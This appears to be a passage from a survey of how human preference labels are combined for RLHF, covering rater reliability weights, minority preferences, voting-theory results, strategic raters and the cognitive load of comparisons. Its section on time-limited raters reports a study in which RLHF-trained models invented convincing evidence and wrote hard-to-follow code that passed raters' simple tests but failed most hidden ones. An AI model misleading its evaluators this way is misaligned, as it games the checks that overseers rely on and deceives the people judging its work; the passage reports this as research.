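Log-odds weights are negative for raters who are wrong more often than right. Hosseini and colleagues use this property in a method that trains a reward model and a trust value for each rater together. If a rater consistently picks the worse response, her trust value becomes negative and the method counts her labels in reverse. They tested it with simulated raters who judged the movements of simulated robots, not text.

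In one task, a robot arm learned to sweep an object into a hole using preferences from three reliable raters and one who always favoured the worse movement. The new method reached a success rate of about 85 percent. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached about half that, and a method that weighted all raters equally stayed near zero. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME wasn't designed for consistently reversed labels. In a walking task, they also tried the Crowd-BT formula with the same reward network, and its score levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for the trust formula.

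A consistently hostile rater could be more useful than one who guessed. With two reliable raters, two who guessed and one hostile rater, the walking robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons. With a third guessing rater in place of the hostile one, it scored 263. Results from so few comparisons varied a lot, but the higher score with the hostile rater fits the log-odds formula, which gives no weight to raters who guess.

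Reversing hostile raters' labels depends on the majority being right. If every score and every trust value changes sign, the model's predictions stay the same, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell which version is correct. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and equal trust, so the larger group of raters determines which version the model reaches. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one hostile rater, the scores were never reversed. With one reliable rater and three hostile ones, they were always reversed, and the model flipped the labels of the only reliable rater.

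### Rewarding conformity

The methods in this section that don't use an answer key all estimate a rater's reliability from how well their labels agree with other labels. This is reasonable if raters who disagree with the rest are making mistakes, but it also treats differences in preference as errors.

Dawid-Skene with one reliability per rater can give careful raters zero weight because their preferences differ from the majority's. Suppose ten raters each pick the response they prefer 90 percent of the time. On half of the comparisons, they all prefer the same response. On the other half, seven prefer short answers and three prefer long ones. Starting from the majority vote, the method will estimate the reliability of the seven at about 0.9. The three match the estimated labels 90 percent of the time on the first half and 10 percent on the second, which averages 0.5, so they get zero weight,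 the same as raters who click at random. They lose their influence even on comparisons where they agree with the majority.

The result is worse if the two groups disagree on every comparison. The three raters have an estimated reliability of 0.1 and a weight of −2.20, so each of their votes for the long answer counts as strong support for the short one, and a 7–3 split becomes as convincing as a unanimous vote.

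Reliability weighting can reduce a minority's influence more than majority voting does, because each time minority raters disagree with the majority, their votes count for less in every other comparison. Under majority voting, they are outvoted on some comparisons but keep an equal vote in the next one.

Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection, writing that their "true preference" only serves to combine diverse labels into a coherent signal and isn't meant to force a single correct answer. But the calculation is the same either way, so a consistent minority still gets low weights. Their benchmarks can't detect the harm because they measure how often one AI judge prefers the model's responses, not how different groups of people would rate them.

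A better defence is to limit the method to questions with a correct answer. If the task is to spot factual errors, a rater who keeps disagreeing with careful colleagues is probably less reliable. But this doesn't help with questions of taste, and many comparisons involve both fact and taste.

Another reply is to base the weights on something other than consensus, such as gold questions or repeated items, which a later section covers. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines a rater's agreement with others and her agreement with herself. The three raters who like long answers would score well on self-agreement.

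### Finding a minority in the votes

Chhan and colleagues claim that their rater weights can reveal a minority, so that the developer doesn't mistake it for noise. They simulated 15 people judging a hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly, and four to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of roughly zero. With 150 people, split 110 to 40, a standard clustering method found two groups without being given the number in advance. Combining the labels within each group then gave error rates of about 1 percent for the minority and zero for the majority.

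Later in training, the raters' weights no longer distinguished the two groups. The robot had learned to do both things at once, so its movements satisfied both groups and their votes stopped conflicting. A developer can therefore find a minority only by asking raters about responses on which it disagrees with the majority. The demonstration also used simulated people with two clear-cut goals, and everyone judged every comparison. Human raters who disagree about only some prompts would be harder to separate.

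A simpler check is to measure how often the low-weight raters agree with each other. In the example with ten raters, someone who likes long answers agrees with someone who likes short ones 50 percent of the time, as a random clicker would. But two people who like long answers agree 82 percent of the time, while two random clickers agree only 50 percent of the time. This check also requires raters to judge some of the same comparisons.

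Neither approach can show why a group disagrees. Chhan and colleagues use mathematics from earlier work on detecting "cartels", small groups that try to steer the result away from the truth, but they reinterpret a cartel as a minority with different goals. Several raters who misread the instructions in the same way would produce the same pattern. The developer has to read the group's comparisons, or ask its members why they disagree, before deciding whether to correct their labels or give their preferences a fair share of the weight.

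## Combining judgements when raters want different things

When raters want different things, a developer has to decide what role the raters play before choosing how to combine their labels. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Under extension, raters apply the designers' own standards to new cases. Under evidence, their labels help the designers learn either a fact (is this dosage correct?) or what a community thinks (is this word offensive?). Under authority, raters settle the matter as representatives of the public, so their choice counts because of who they are, not because it is likely to be correct.

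| Role | Whom to recruit | How to combine conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | One winner, since disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | One winner, by the reasoning of the jury theorem |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Needs a moral argument, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

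Coyne classifies InstructGPT as "extension" because its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favoured raters who agreed with them. The approach of Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, is closer to "evidence" because they let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't select them for agreement. The "jury learning" of Gordon and colleagues (2022) leans towards "authority" because the developer states which groups should decide a question and in what proportions.

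Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of each. A developer who recruits a representative sample and then drops the raters who often disagree with company policy no longer has a representative sample. Giving less weight to raters who often disagree with the consensus has a similar effect. Instructions can also leave the role unclear. If raters are told only that responses should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some will apply what they take to be company policy and others their own views. Coyne suggests this may partly explain low agreement between raters.

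Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality. The raters' role might be extension for tone, evidence for factual accuracy, and authority for whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. The developer still has to decide how much each quality counts, and which of these roles raters should have in that decision.

### One population, two winners

Suppose 60 percent of raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 4. A majority prefers A, but the average value is 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is better if the aim is to satisfy people as much as possible on average.

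A developer who pools the labels sees neither the groups nor the values. If each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using her own values as the scores, members of the first group pick A 73.1 percent of the time and members of the second pick it 1.8 percent of the time. The pooled share for A is

0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.446,

or about 45 percent. A reward model fitted to these labels scores B higher and so agrees with the average, but only because of how noisily these people choose. The table multiplies every gap in value by the same number before applying the formula. A larger multiplier means more consistent choices.

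| Multiplier | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for A | 48% | 42% | 45% | 53% | 60% |

The winner changes at a multiplier of about 1.6, even though nobody's values have changed. Noise helps here because people make more errors when they care less, so their error rate indicates how strongly they care. If nobody made errors, a mild preference would produce the same labels as a strong one, and the pooled result would be a plain majority vote.

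One group of raters may also read more carefully than another. If only the first group becomes twice as consistent, the share for A rises to 54 percent and A wins. The more careful group gains influence over the model, whether or not the outcome matters more to it.

### What anonymous labels can't reveal

The same 45 percent could come from a different population. Suppose 20 percent of raters value A at 4 and B at 0, and the other 80 percent value A at 0 and B at 0.79. The pooled share for A is again about 45 percent, but A now has the higher average value, 0.80 against 0.63. With one anonymous label per person, no amount of data would distinguish the two populations.

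Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. If there are at least two responses and two types of rater, and the chance of choosing a response varies smoothly with its value, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how the responses rank by average value.

A second label from each person helps distinguish the two populations. If every rater judged the comparison twice, independently, 32 percent of the first population would pick A both times, against 27 percent of the second. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and then approximately correct the DPO loss for that variation. They also derive an exact loss that requires a label from every type of rater on every comparison. It uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree, and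 they prove that no exact loss of this kind can use the rest.

Asking raters for scores instead of choices would avoid the problem in theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that fitting a model to people's stated values by least squares recovers the average value even when the data don't identify the raters. In the first population, the average scores would be 0.6 and 1.6. But the method requires raters to share a scale, and the generous and strict raters described earlier don't.

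Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They trained it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no record of who had judged which. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted, and penalizing responses with wide ranges made the model much less likely to prefer answers to prompts designed to defeat its safety training. A wide range is a useful warning of disagreement but may not measure it accurately, since Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimators can't recover the variation in preferences from anonymous labels.

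### Pooled labels as a Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled fit ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that gives no points to each voter's last choice, one point to the second-to-last, and so on. This is equivalent to ranking the responses by how often each would win against another response picked at random.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to pooled labels rank responses in the same order as the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. It covers any influence on the labels that is not an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity and instructions.

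Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes everyone chooses without error.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B ranks first, although 60 percent of raters think A is the best of the three. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.5 for B, 1.2 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that A will beat B 42 percent of the time, but the actual rate is 60 percent.

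There is a case for choosing B, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent of raters rank A last. C's effect on the result is harder to defend. No rater ranks C first, yet including it changes the winner from A to B.

The mix of responses in the dataset therefore affects which one ranks highest. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of rater. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2 percent of the data and the other two are equally common, the pooled fit ranks the second response highest. At 4 percent, it ranks the first response highest. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change these rankings, since the example already assumes unlimited data.

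They also show how the pooled fit can favour a response that few people want much. In their example, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but rank first. They win only about 50.3 percent of comparisons with either of the others, but training towards the highest score can make a model produce them consistently.

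### Cycles and voting axioms

Voting theorists judge a rule by the properties, or axioms, it satisfies. A response that beats every other response in a majority vote is the Condorcet winner, and a rule that always ranks the Condorcet winner first is Condorcet consistent. In the example with three responses, A is the Condorcet winner but the Borda count ranks it second, so fitting Bradley-Terry scores to pooled labels isn't Condorcet consistent.

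Sometimes no such winner exists, because the majorities form a cycle like the one described earlier. Suppose one third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, so more careful raters would not remove the cycle.

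*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests aggregation methods against two requirements. Pareto optimality means that if every rater prefers one response to another, the final ranking must place it higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the method must return it.

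When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, and each rater's own ranking has the same form, the Bradley-Terry loss fails both requirements, as does a broad family of similar losses. They fail even if every rater ranks every response. Failing Pareto optimality is the more surprising result, since it means overruling a unanimous preference. In the proof, all raters rank two nearly identical responses in the same order. Much larger differences between other responses determine the feature weights, and those weights rank the two similar responses in the opposite order.

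Replacing each set of votes with its majority label restores pairwise majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that, in their setting, no rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their method builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that the reward model can place there without contradicting any unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most wins. The method satisfies both requirements, but the developer must know the majority's choice on every pair and which pairs are unanimous.

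Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reach a more favourable conclusion about majority labels. If the reward model can give each response any score, and every rater has ranked all the responses, fitting Bradley-Terry to majority labels reproduces the Copeland ranking and satisfies Pareto optimality as well as Condorcet and pairwise majority consistency. In the example above, A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. The two papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about which scores the reward model can give. Real reward models fall between these assumptions, because the score is typically a weighted sum of features but training can change the features.

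Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF already has some of these properties. If exactly one rater judges each pair of responses, every result is 100 to 0, and any response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest fitted score. They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice. But the "majority" in this theorem is one rater per pair. If a different, randomly chosen rater judges each pair in the example, A wins both its comparisons 36 percent of the time, B wins both its comparisons 40 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24 percent of the time. The theorem shows that the reward model follows the labels, but those labels may not reflect what most people want. And when a reward model learns from many similar prompts at once, the 60–40 splits reappear in the data and the fitted scores again follow the Borda count.

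All these results treat responses as candidates on a fixed list. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing Dai and Fleisig (2024), notes that this fits language models poorly because the possible responses are practically endless and the model that writes them changes as the data come in.

### Average value or the worst-off group

Majority rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel. In the first example, it chooses A, which has an average value of 0.6, even though B has an average of 1.6. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the best possible average divided by the average the method achieves. The distortion of majority rule in this example is about 2.7.

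One worst-case analysis of several training methods assumes that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows her own Bradley-Terry model, with the gaps in value multiplied by β. A method's distortion is the best possible average value divided by the average value the method achieves. If each rater gives only one label, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 on some population. At β = 5, a rater who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so every method achieves at most about 40 percent of the best possible average value on some population.

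RLHF and DPO have a worst-case distortion of at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its reference version. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback matches the lower bound of about β/2 in every setting the paper studies. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, it would produce each response a third of the time. These distortion figures are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't predict how much value a typical model loses.

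Some developers may care less about the average benefit to users than about which users are harmed. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but harms poorer students a great deal.

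MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, protects the worst-off group instead. In the first example, a model that gives A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent gives each group an average value of 0.8. Any other mixture leaves one group worse off. But the average over everyone is also 0.8, half of what always giving B would achieve.

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons don't contain enough information to say who is worst off. Suppose the second group's values are 1 for A and 5 for B, instead of 0 and 4. Its members would make the same choices, because choices depend only on the gap between the two values. But the worst-off group now does best if the model always gives A. B's average is still higher by 1. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only way to combine values so that adding a constant to one group's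 values never changes the ranking of responses.

This is a serious problem for MaxMin, though a developer can avoid it by fixing a zero point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the original model's responses. The labels can't determine that zero point, so the developer has to choose it on other grounds. Averaging also needs an assumption from outside the labels, because it treats a gap of 4 as four times as important as a gap of 1. The labels support this only if all raters' choices are equally noisy. If the second group was just more careful, averaging gives its preferences extra weight for that care rather than for greater need.

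### Group weights

A simpler remedy is to weight the groups' labels to match their shares of the public, which, unlike reliability weighting, requires no judgement about who is right. Suppose the public splits 60–40 as before, but 80 percent of the raters come from the first group. The pooled labels then favour A by 59 to 41. Giving each label from the first group a weight of 0.75 and each from the second a weight of 2 brings the share for A back down to 45 percent.

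To weight raters by group, the developer has to know which group each rater belongs to and which divisions matter. A small group's labels are also noisier, and a large weight amplifies the noise. Coyne thinks extra weight for a minority could make sense when raters provide evidence or hold authority, but probably not when they extend the designers' judgement. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) instead adjust the weights during training, giving priority to the groups on which the model is doing worst.

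### A reward model for each person

The developer can also stop looking for a single set of scores. Training a full reward model for every rater would need far more labels than any one person provides, so Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, have raters share most of the model. A network learns features of responses from everyone's labels together, and each rater has only a short list of personal weights:

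personal score = sum of (personal weight × feature of the response).

Suppose a response scores 3 on one feature and 1 on another. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives it 2.6, and a rater with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gives it 1.2. Once the features are fixed, adding a new person means estimating only that person's few weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

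Park and colleagues assume that the original raters' weights vary enough to cover every dimension of the shared features. If none of them cared about a quality, the features may not represent it, and a new rater who does will get a poor fit however many labels she provides. When raters have given too few labels even for this method, Park and colleagues group similar people and fit one model per group. Larger groups provide more data for each model but mix more varied tastes.

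Freedman uses personal reward models as a jury, which doesn't require a separate chatbot for each person. The language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. The developer can change the jury or the rule without retraining the language model, and can inspect how each juror voted.

Freedman's main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each juror's next choice. Adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the outcome under this rule, whereas under a plain count of first choices, two similar responses can split their support and both lose. In a demonstration with simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, changing either the make-up of the jury or the voting rule could change the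 result substantially. The demonstration reduced the raters' values to a few weights, which would be much harder to do for real people.

### Is one shared model good enough?

If everyone in the first example got a personal response, the one they preferred, the average value would be 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the best shared response. Nobody would have to accept a response they liked less, and no voting rule would be necessary.

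But a developer often doesn't know what kind of person is asking, and then one policy has to serve everybody. Individual reward models also cost more to train and store. Shirali and colleagues add that a common standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. Enjoying flattering falsehoods doesn't give a user a good claim to a model that provides them.

People also have preferences about what the model tells others. Stanford's *Aggregation* calls these preferences "nosy" and gives the example of not wanting anyone to receive bomb-building instructions. Personalization can't satisfy such a preference, because it concerns the responses other people receive. There isn't always a neat compromise, either. Sen proved in 1970 that when people have preferences about one another's choices, a rule that lets each person make some private choice can conflict with a preference everybody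 shares.

Coyne makes a different argument for keeping some decisions with the company. A chatbot's style is partly the developer's own business, and when designers set the standards, it is clear who is responsible for the results. The argument is much weaker for political questions, where following it would let a few designers decide for millions of users.

Developers of a shared model can still look for agreement across groups. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social network X, estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's political outlook and scores a note on the support that remains. A note needs approval from people who usually disagree, so a large faction can't get one approved alone. This method suits responses that could satisfy both sides, but in the first example A and B each have no support from one of the groups.

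### Raters who vote strategically

Any rule that combines conflicting preferences gives people a reason to misreport their own. In the example with three responses, B wins the Borda count with an average of 70 percent against 60 for A. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, a comparison that doesn't involve A, B's average falls below 60 percent and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that preference learning creates this incentive in general, but their result isn't evidence that raters act on it. To do so, the supporters of A have to want a particular outcome and know roughly how others will vote, and a paid rater who never uses the model has little reason to bother. The risk looks greater when a developer collects feedback from users or invites the public to help set a model's political behaviour. Park and colleagues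 point to online ratings, where people give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view.

Switching to another voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if three or more outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, every non-random rule either gives one voter all the power or sometimes rewards lying.

When preferences have a simple shape, using the median gives raters no reason to misreport what they want. Suppose three raters want responses of 50, 100 and 400 words, and each is less happy the further a response is from that length. If the developer uses the average, 183 words, the third rater can claim to want 1,000 and raise it to 383. The median stays at 100 words if she claims any length above that. She could change it only by asking for less than 100, which would move it further from what she wants. Most differences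 between responses can't be measured on a single scale like length, so the median has limited use.

Another option is to discourage lying by attaching a cost to each rater's report. Park and colleagues ask each rater for a probability for every response instead of a single choice, and use ideas from auction theory to set the costs. They prove that the right costs make honesty the best strategy whatever other raters do. The proof assumes that a rater cares only about the cost and how close the combined result is to her own view, but someone with a strong political motive might willingly accept the cost of lying.

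*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines strategyproofness in terms of the finished language model. Training is strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model that better fits her own values by labelling as if she had different preferences, regardless of the other raters' data. A looser version allows her to gain up to a small amount ε. This may be enough to keep raters honest in practice if learning to cheat takes more effort than the gain is worth.

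## The mental work of comparing two responses

A rater comparing two responses may read both closely or skim them and pick the one that looks better. The developer gets the same kind of label either way. How closely the rater reads depends partly on the comparison's cognitive load, meaning the mental work it requires.

### The steps of a comparison

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, describe what a rater has to do before she can choose. Their account leaves out checking facts. With that added, there are six steps:

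1. Understand the prompt and any conversation before it.
2. Read both responses.
3. Match the parts that correspond. Both answers about the sea may explain where the salt comes from, but in different places and different words.
4. Check the claims that differ. If one answer says that rivers carry the salt from rocks and the other says that it comes from icebergs, she has to know or find out which is right.
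5. Weigh the differences, such as a factual error against a clearer explanation.
6. Give the answer.

Length adds most to the work of matching sentences in one response with sentences in the other. Two responses of five sentences each have 25 possible pairs, and two responses of twenty sentences each have 400. Nobody checks every pair, but with longer responses the rater has to remember more of the first while she reads the second, or keep going back to it.

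Raters read more slowly when they don't know the subject, and they may be unable to check the claims without research. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked raters to mark specific kinds of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters agreed at 0.94 on whether a response had refused the request, which anyone can see, but only at 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

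Comparing responses on several criteria is harder because the rater has to judge each criterion and then decide how much it counts. Her judgment on one criterion may also affect her judgment on another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no more likely than others to contain factual errors or contradict themselves, yet raters marked them down for both. The researchers suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences their answers about particular errors.

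### Measuring the load

The usual questionnaire for measuring mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. These ratings are subjective, so researchers also look at time and errors. A slow judgement may mean that the comparison was hard or that the rater was conscientious. Errors are more direct evidence, but counting them requires a correct answer, and most comparisons don't have one.

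One experiment shows how hard the questionnaire can be to interpret. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, GPT-4's answers to a question in three formats: a single response, ten responses, and ten responses with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. Each person filled in the NASA-TLX after each format, and the scores did not differ significantly between formats.

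Swoopes and colleagues offer three possible explanations for not detecting a difference in effort between reading one response and reading ten. The study may have had too few people, the ten responses may have been too similar to be demanding, or participants may not have read them thoroughly. The time limits make the last explanation plausible. People had up to two minutes for one response but only four for ten without highlighting, or 24 seconds each. They also considered the same question every time, so by the later rounds they had already thought about the answer. A low score can therefore mean that people did less of the work rather than that the work was easy.

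### Satisficing and shortcuts

The survey researcher Krosnick gave an influential account of this behaviour in 1991. Answering a question well means interpreting it, recalling what is relevant, forming a judgement and reporting it. People who don't want to do all of that may satisfice, a term from the economist Herbert Simon for settling on the first acceptable option. In the mild form, they go through every step carelessly, while in the strong form they skip the recall and judgement and give any answer that looks reasonable. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is hard and when people have less ability or motivation.

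His theory is about surveys, but a long comparison on an unfamiliar subject, done for a fixed fee, meets all three conditions. A rater who satisfices looks for something she can judge at a glance, such as a response's length, headings, bullet points, or confident tone. These cues can help, since a longer answer may well cover more, but they mislead her when a response has the cue without the quality that usually goes with it.

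To find out what raters' overall scores reflect, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 responses, mostly written by models, to requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each response contained, and another group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing the request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller effects, although they can matter a great deal to a user.

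When one response in a pair answered a different prompt, these raters gave it the lower rating more than 97 percent of the time, so they weren't clicking at random. This kind of check identifies people who don't read at all, but someone who reads for a general impression and never checks a fact will pass it easily.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. They then checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

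The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't a neutral standard, because they knew what they were testing. They also left out refusals, which rose from 3.5 to 24 percent when models had to sound cautious. But the result fits the ratings of overall quality, which had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a response seemed. That correlation alone wouldn't show a bias, because good responses may sound more confident.

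The evidence on length is less direct. Hosking and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues (2023), who found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39 percent of the time, although 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference partly to the answers' wordy, chatty style, which combines length with tone. Formatting may have a similar effect, since headings make a response look organized before anyone has read it, but these experiments didn't isolate that effect.

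If raters reward confidence, training can make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, with a Cohere model trained on preference scores in a different way. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The two models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF was the cause.

### Raters with a time limit

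Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this more directly by having people judge a model's work before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

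The raters had a financial incentive to judge carefully. The reading task paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the programming task paid between $1 and $9, depending on the answer and the student's confidence. The raters did not know which version of the model had produced the work.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model that learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human labels for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They did this to imitate the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

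| Result before and after RLHF | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often raters approved the work | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| All judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong work that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' work was barely more correct after RLHF, so most of the extra approval was for work that only looked better. In the first column, raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance on a question with two possible answers. At that error rate, a majority vote would probably do even worse than a single rater.

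The models had become better at passing the checks people actually made. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so students relied more on simple tests, which the code often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the student tried but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The program written before RLHF failed the student's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

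Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the errors. Students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, so their times couldn't have revealed a difference.

Every rater worked under a time limit, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes more time would have prevented. But the people whose earlier judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the resulting model still misled raters, so giving raters more time when collecting training data may not be enough. The experiment's raters also judged one piece of work as right or wrong instead of comparing two, and the models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

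When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, which shared the raters' weaknesses. One remedy they discuss is to give raters AI tools that divide up the task, write tests or point out flaws.

### Splitting responses into claims

Shi and colleagues built and tested DxHF, an interface that divides up the task by using GPT-4 to split each response into short claims with one piece of information each. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the prompt, and the interface shows the less relevant ones in paler text. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, with a keyword for what they share. The rater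 can still read the original responses in full.

Splitting responses into separate claims helps with the reading and matching steps but doesn't check whether a claim is true. A preliminary simulation used an AI model in place of human raters on 50 comparisons. Scoring separate claims generally led to more accurate choices than scoring whole responses, especially when the researchers added noise to the simulated rater's choices.

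The main study had 160 participants, all native English speakers, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display, choosing the more helpful response and rating their certainty from 1 to 5. The researchers varied which interface came first. They took the comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and counted a choice as accurate if it matched the dataset's label.

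Accuracy was 66.3 percent with DxHF and 61.6 percent with the plain display, a statistically significant difference of 4.7 points. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. When Shi and colleagues excluded people who had rated their certainty at 5, leaving 138 participants, the accuracy gain rose to 6.4 points.

A gain of 4.7 points matters more when accuracy is close to 50 percent. If raters err independently and equally often on every comparison, a majority of five raters who are each 66.3 percent accurate is right about 78 percent of the time. With raters who are 61.6 percent accurate, it takes eleven to do about as well. On those assumptions, adding 18 seconds to each comparison would use less rater time than collecting twice as many labels, unless a plain comparison takes less than about 18 seconds.

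The larger gain for unsure raters is less certain. The two figures come from overlapping groups, with 138 of the 160 people in both, and the researchers don't report a test of whether sure and unsure participants gained differently. People also rated their certainty after using the interfaces, so if DxHF made some of them more confident, it could have influenced who ended up in the smaller group.

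The study used only ten different comparisons, so the result may depend on those texts. They came from a set that excluded short responses and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, which kept participants from simply picking the longer answer. The researchers also removed prompts that required professional knowledge, so the study can't show whether DxHF helps with unfamiliar subjects, where raters may need the most help.

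"Accuracy" here means agreement with the HH-RLHF labels, which record earlier crowdworkers' choices and probably include some mistakes. If 80 percent of the labels are right, and their errors are unrelated to the participants' errors, the participants' true accuracy would be 69 percent with the plain display and 77 percent with DxHF, based on the formula for agreement between two raters. The real gain would then be nearly 8 points, larger than the measured one.

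But the errors may well be related. Suppose the earlier crowdworkers preferred a confident response and overlooked a false claim in it. A participant who notices the false claim in DxHF and picks the other response then counts as wrong. The interface could also raise agreement without improving judgement, by drawing everyone's attention to the same few claims. Shi and colleagues report that answers varied less with DxHF and were closer to the consensus. They see this mainly as a reduction in noise, but acknowledge that the AI that picks out the claims could introduce its own bias. Comparisons with a known factual error in one response would better test whether raters had become more accurate.

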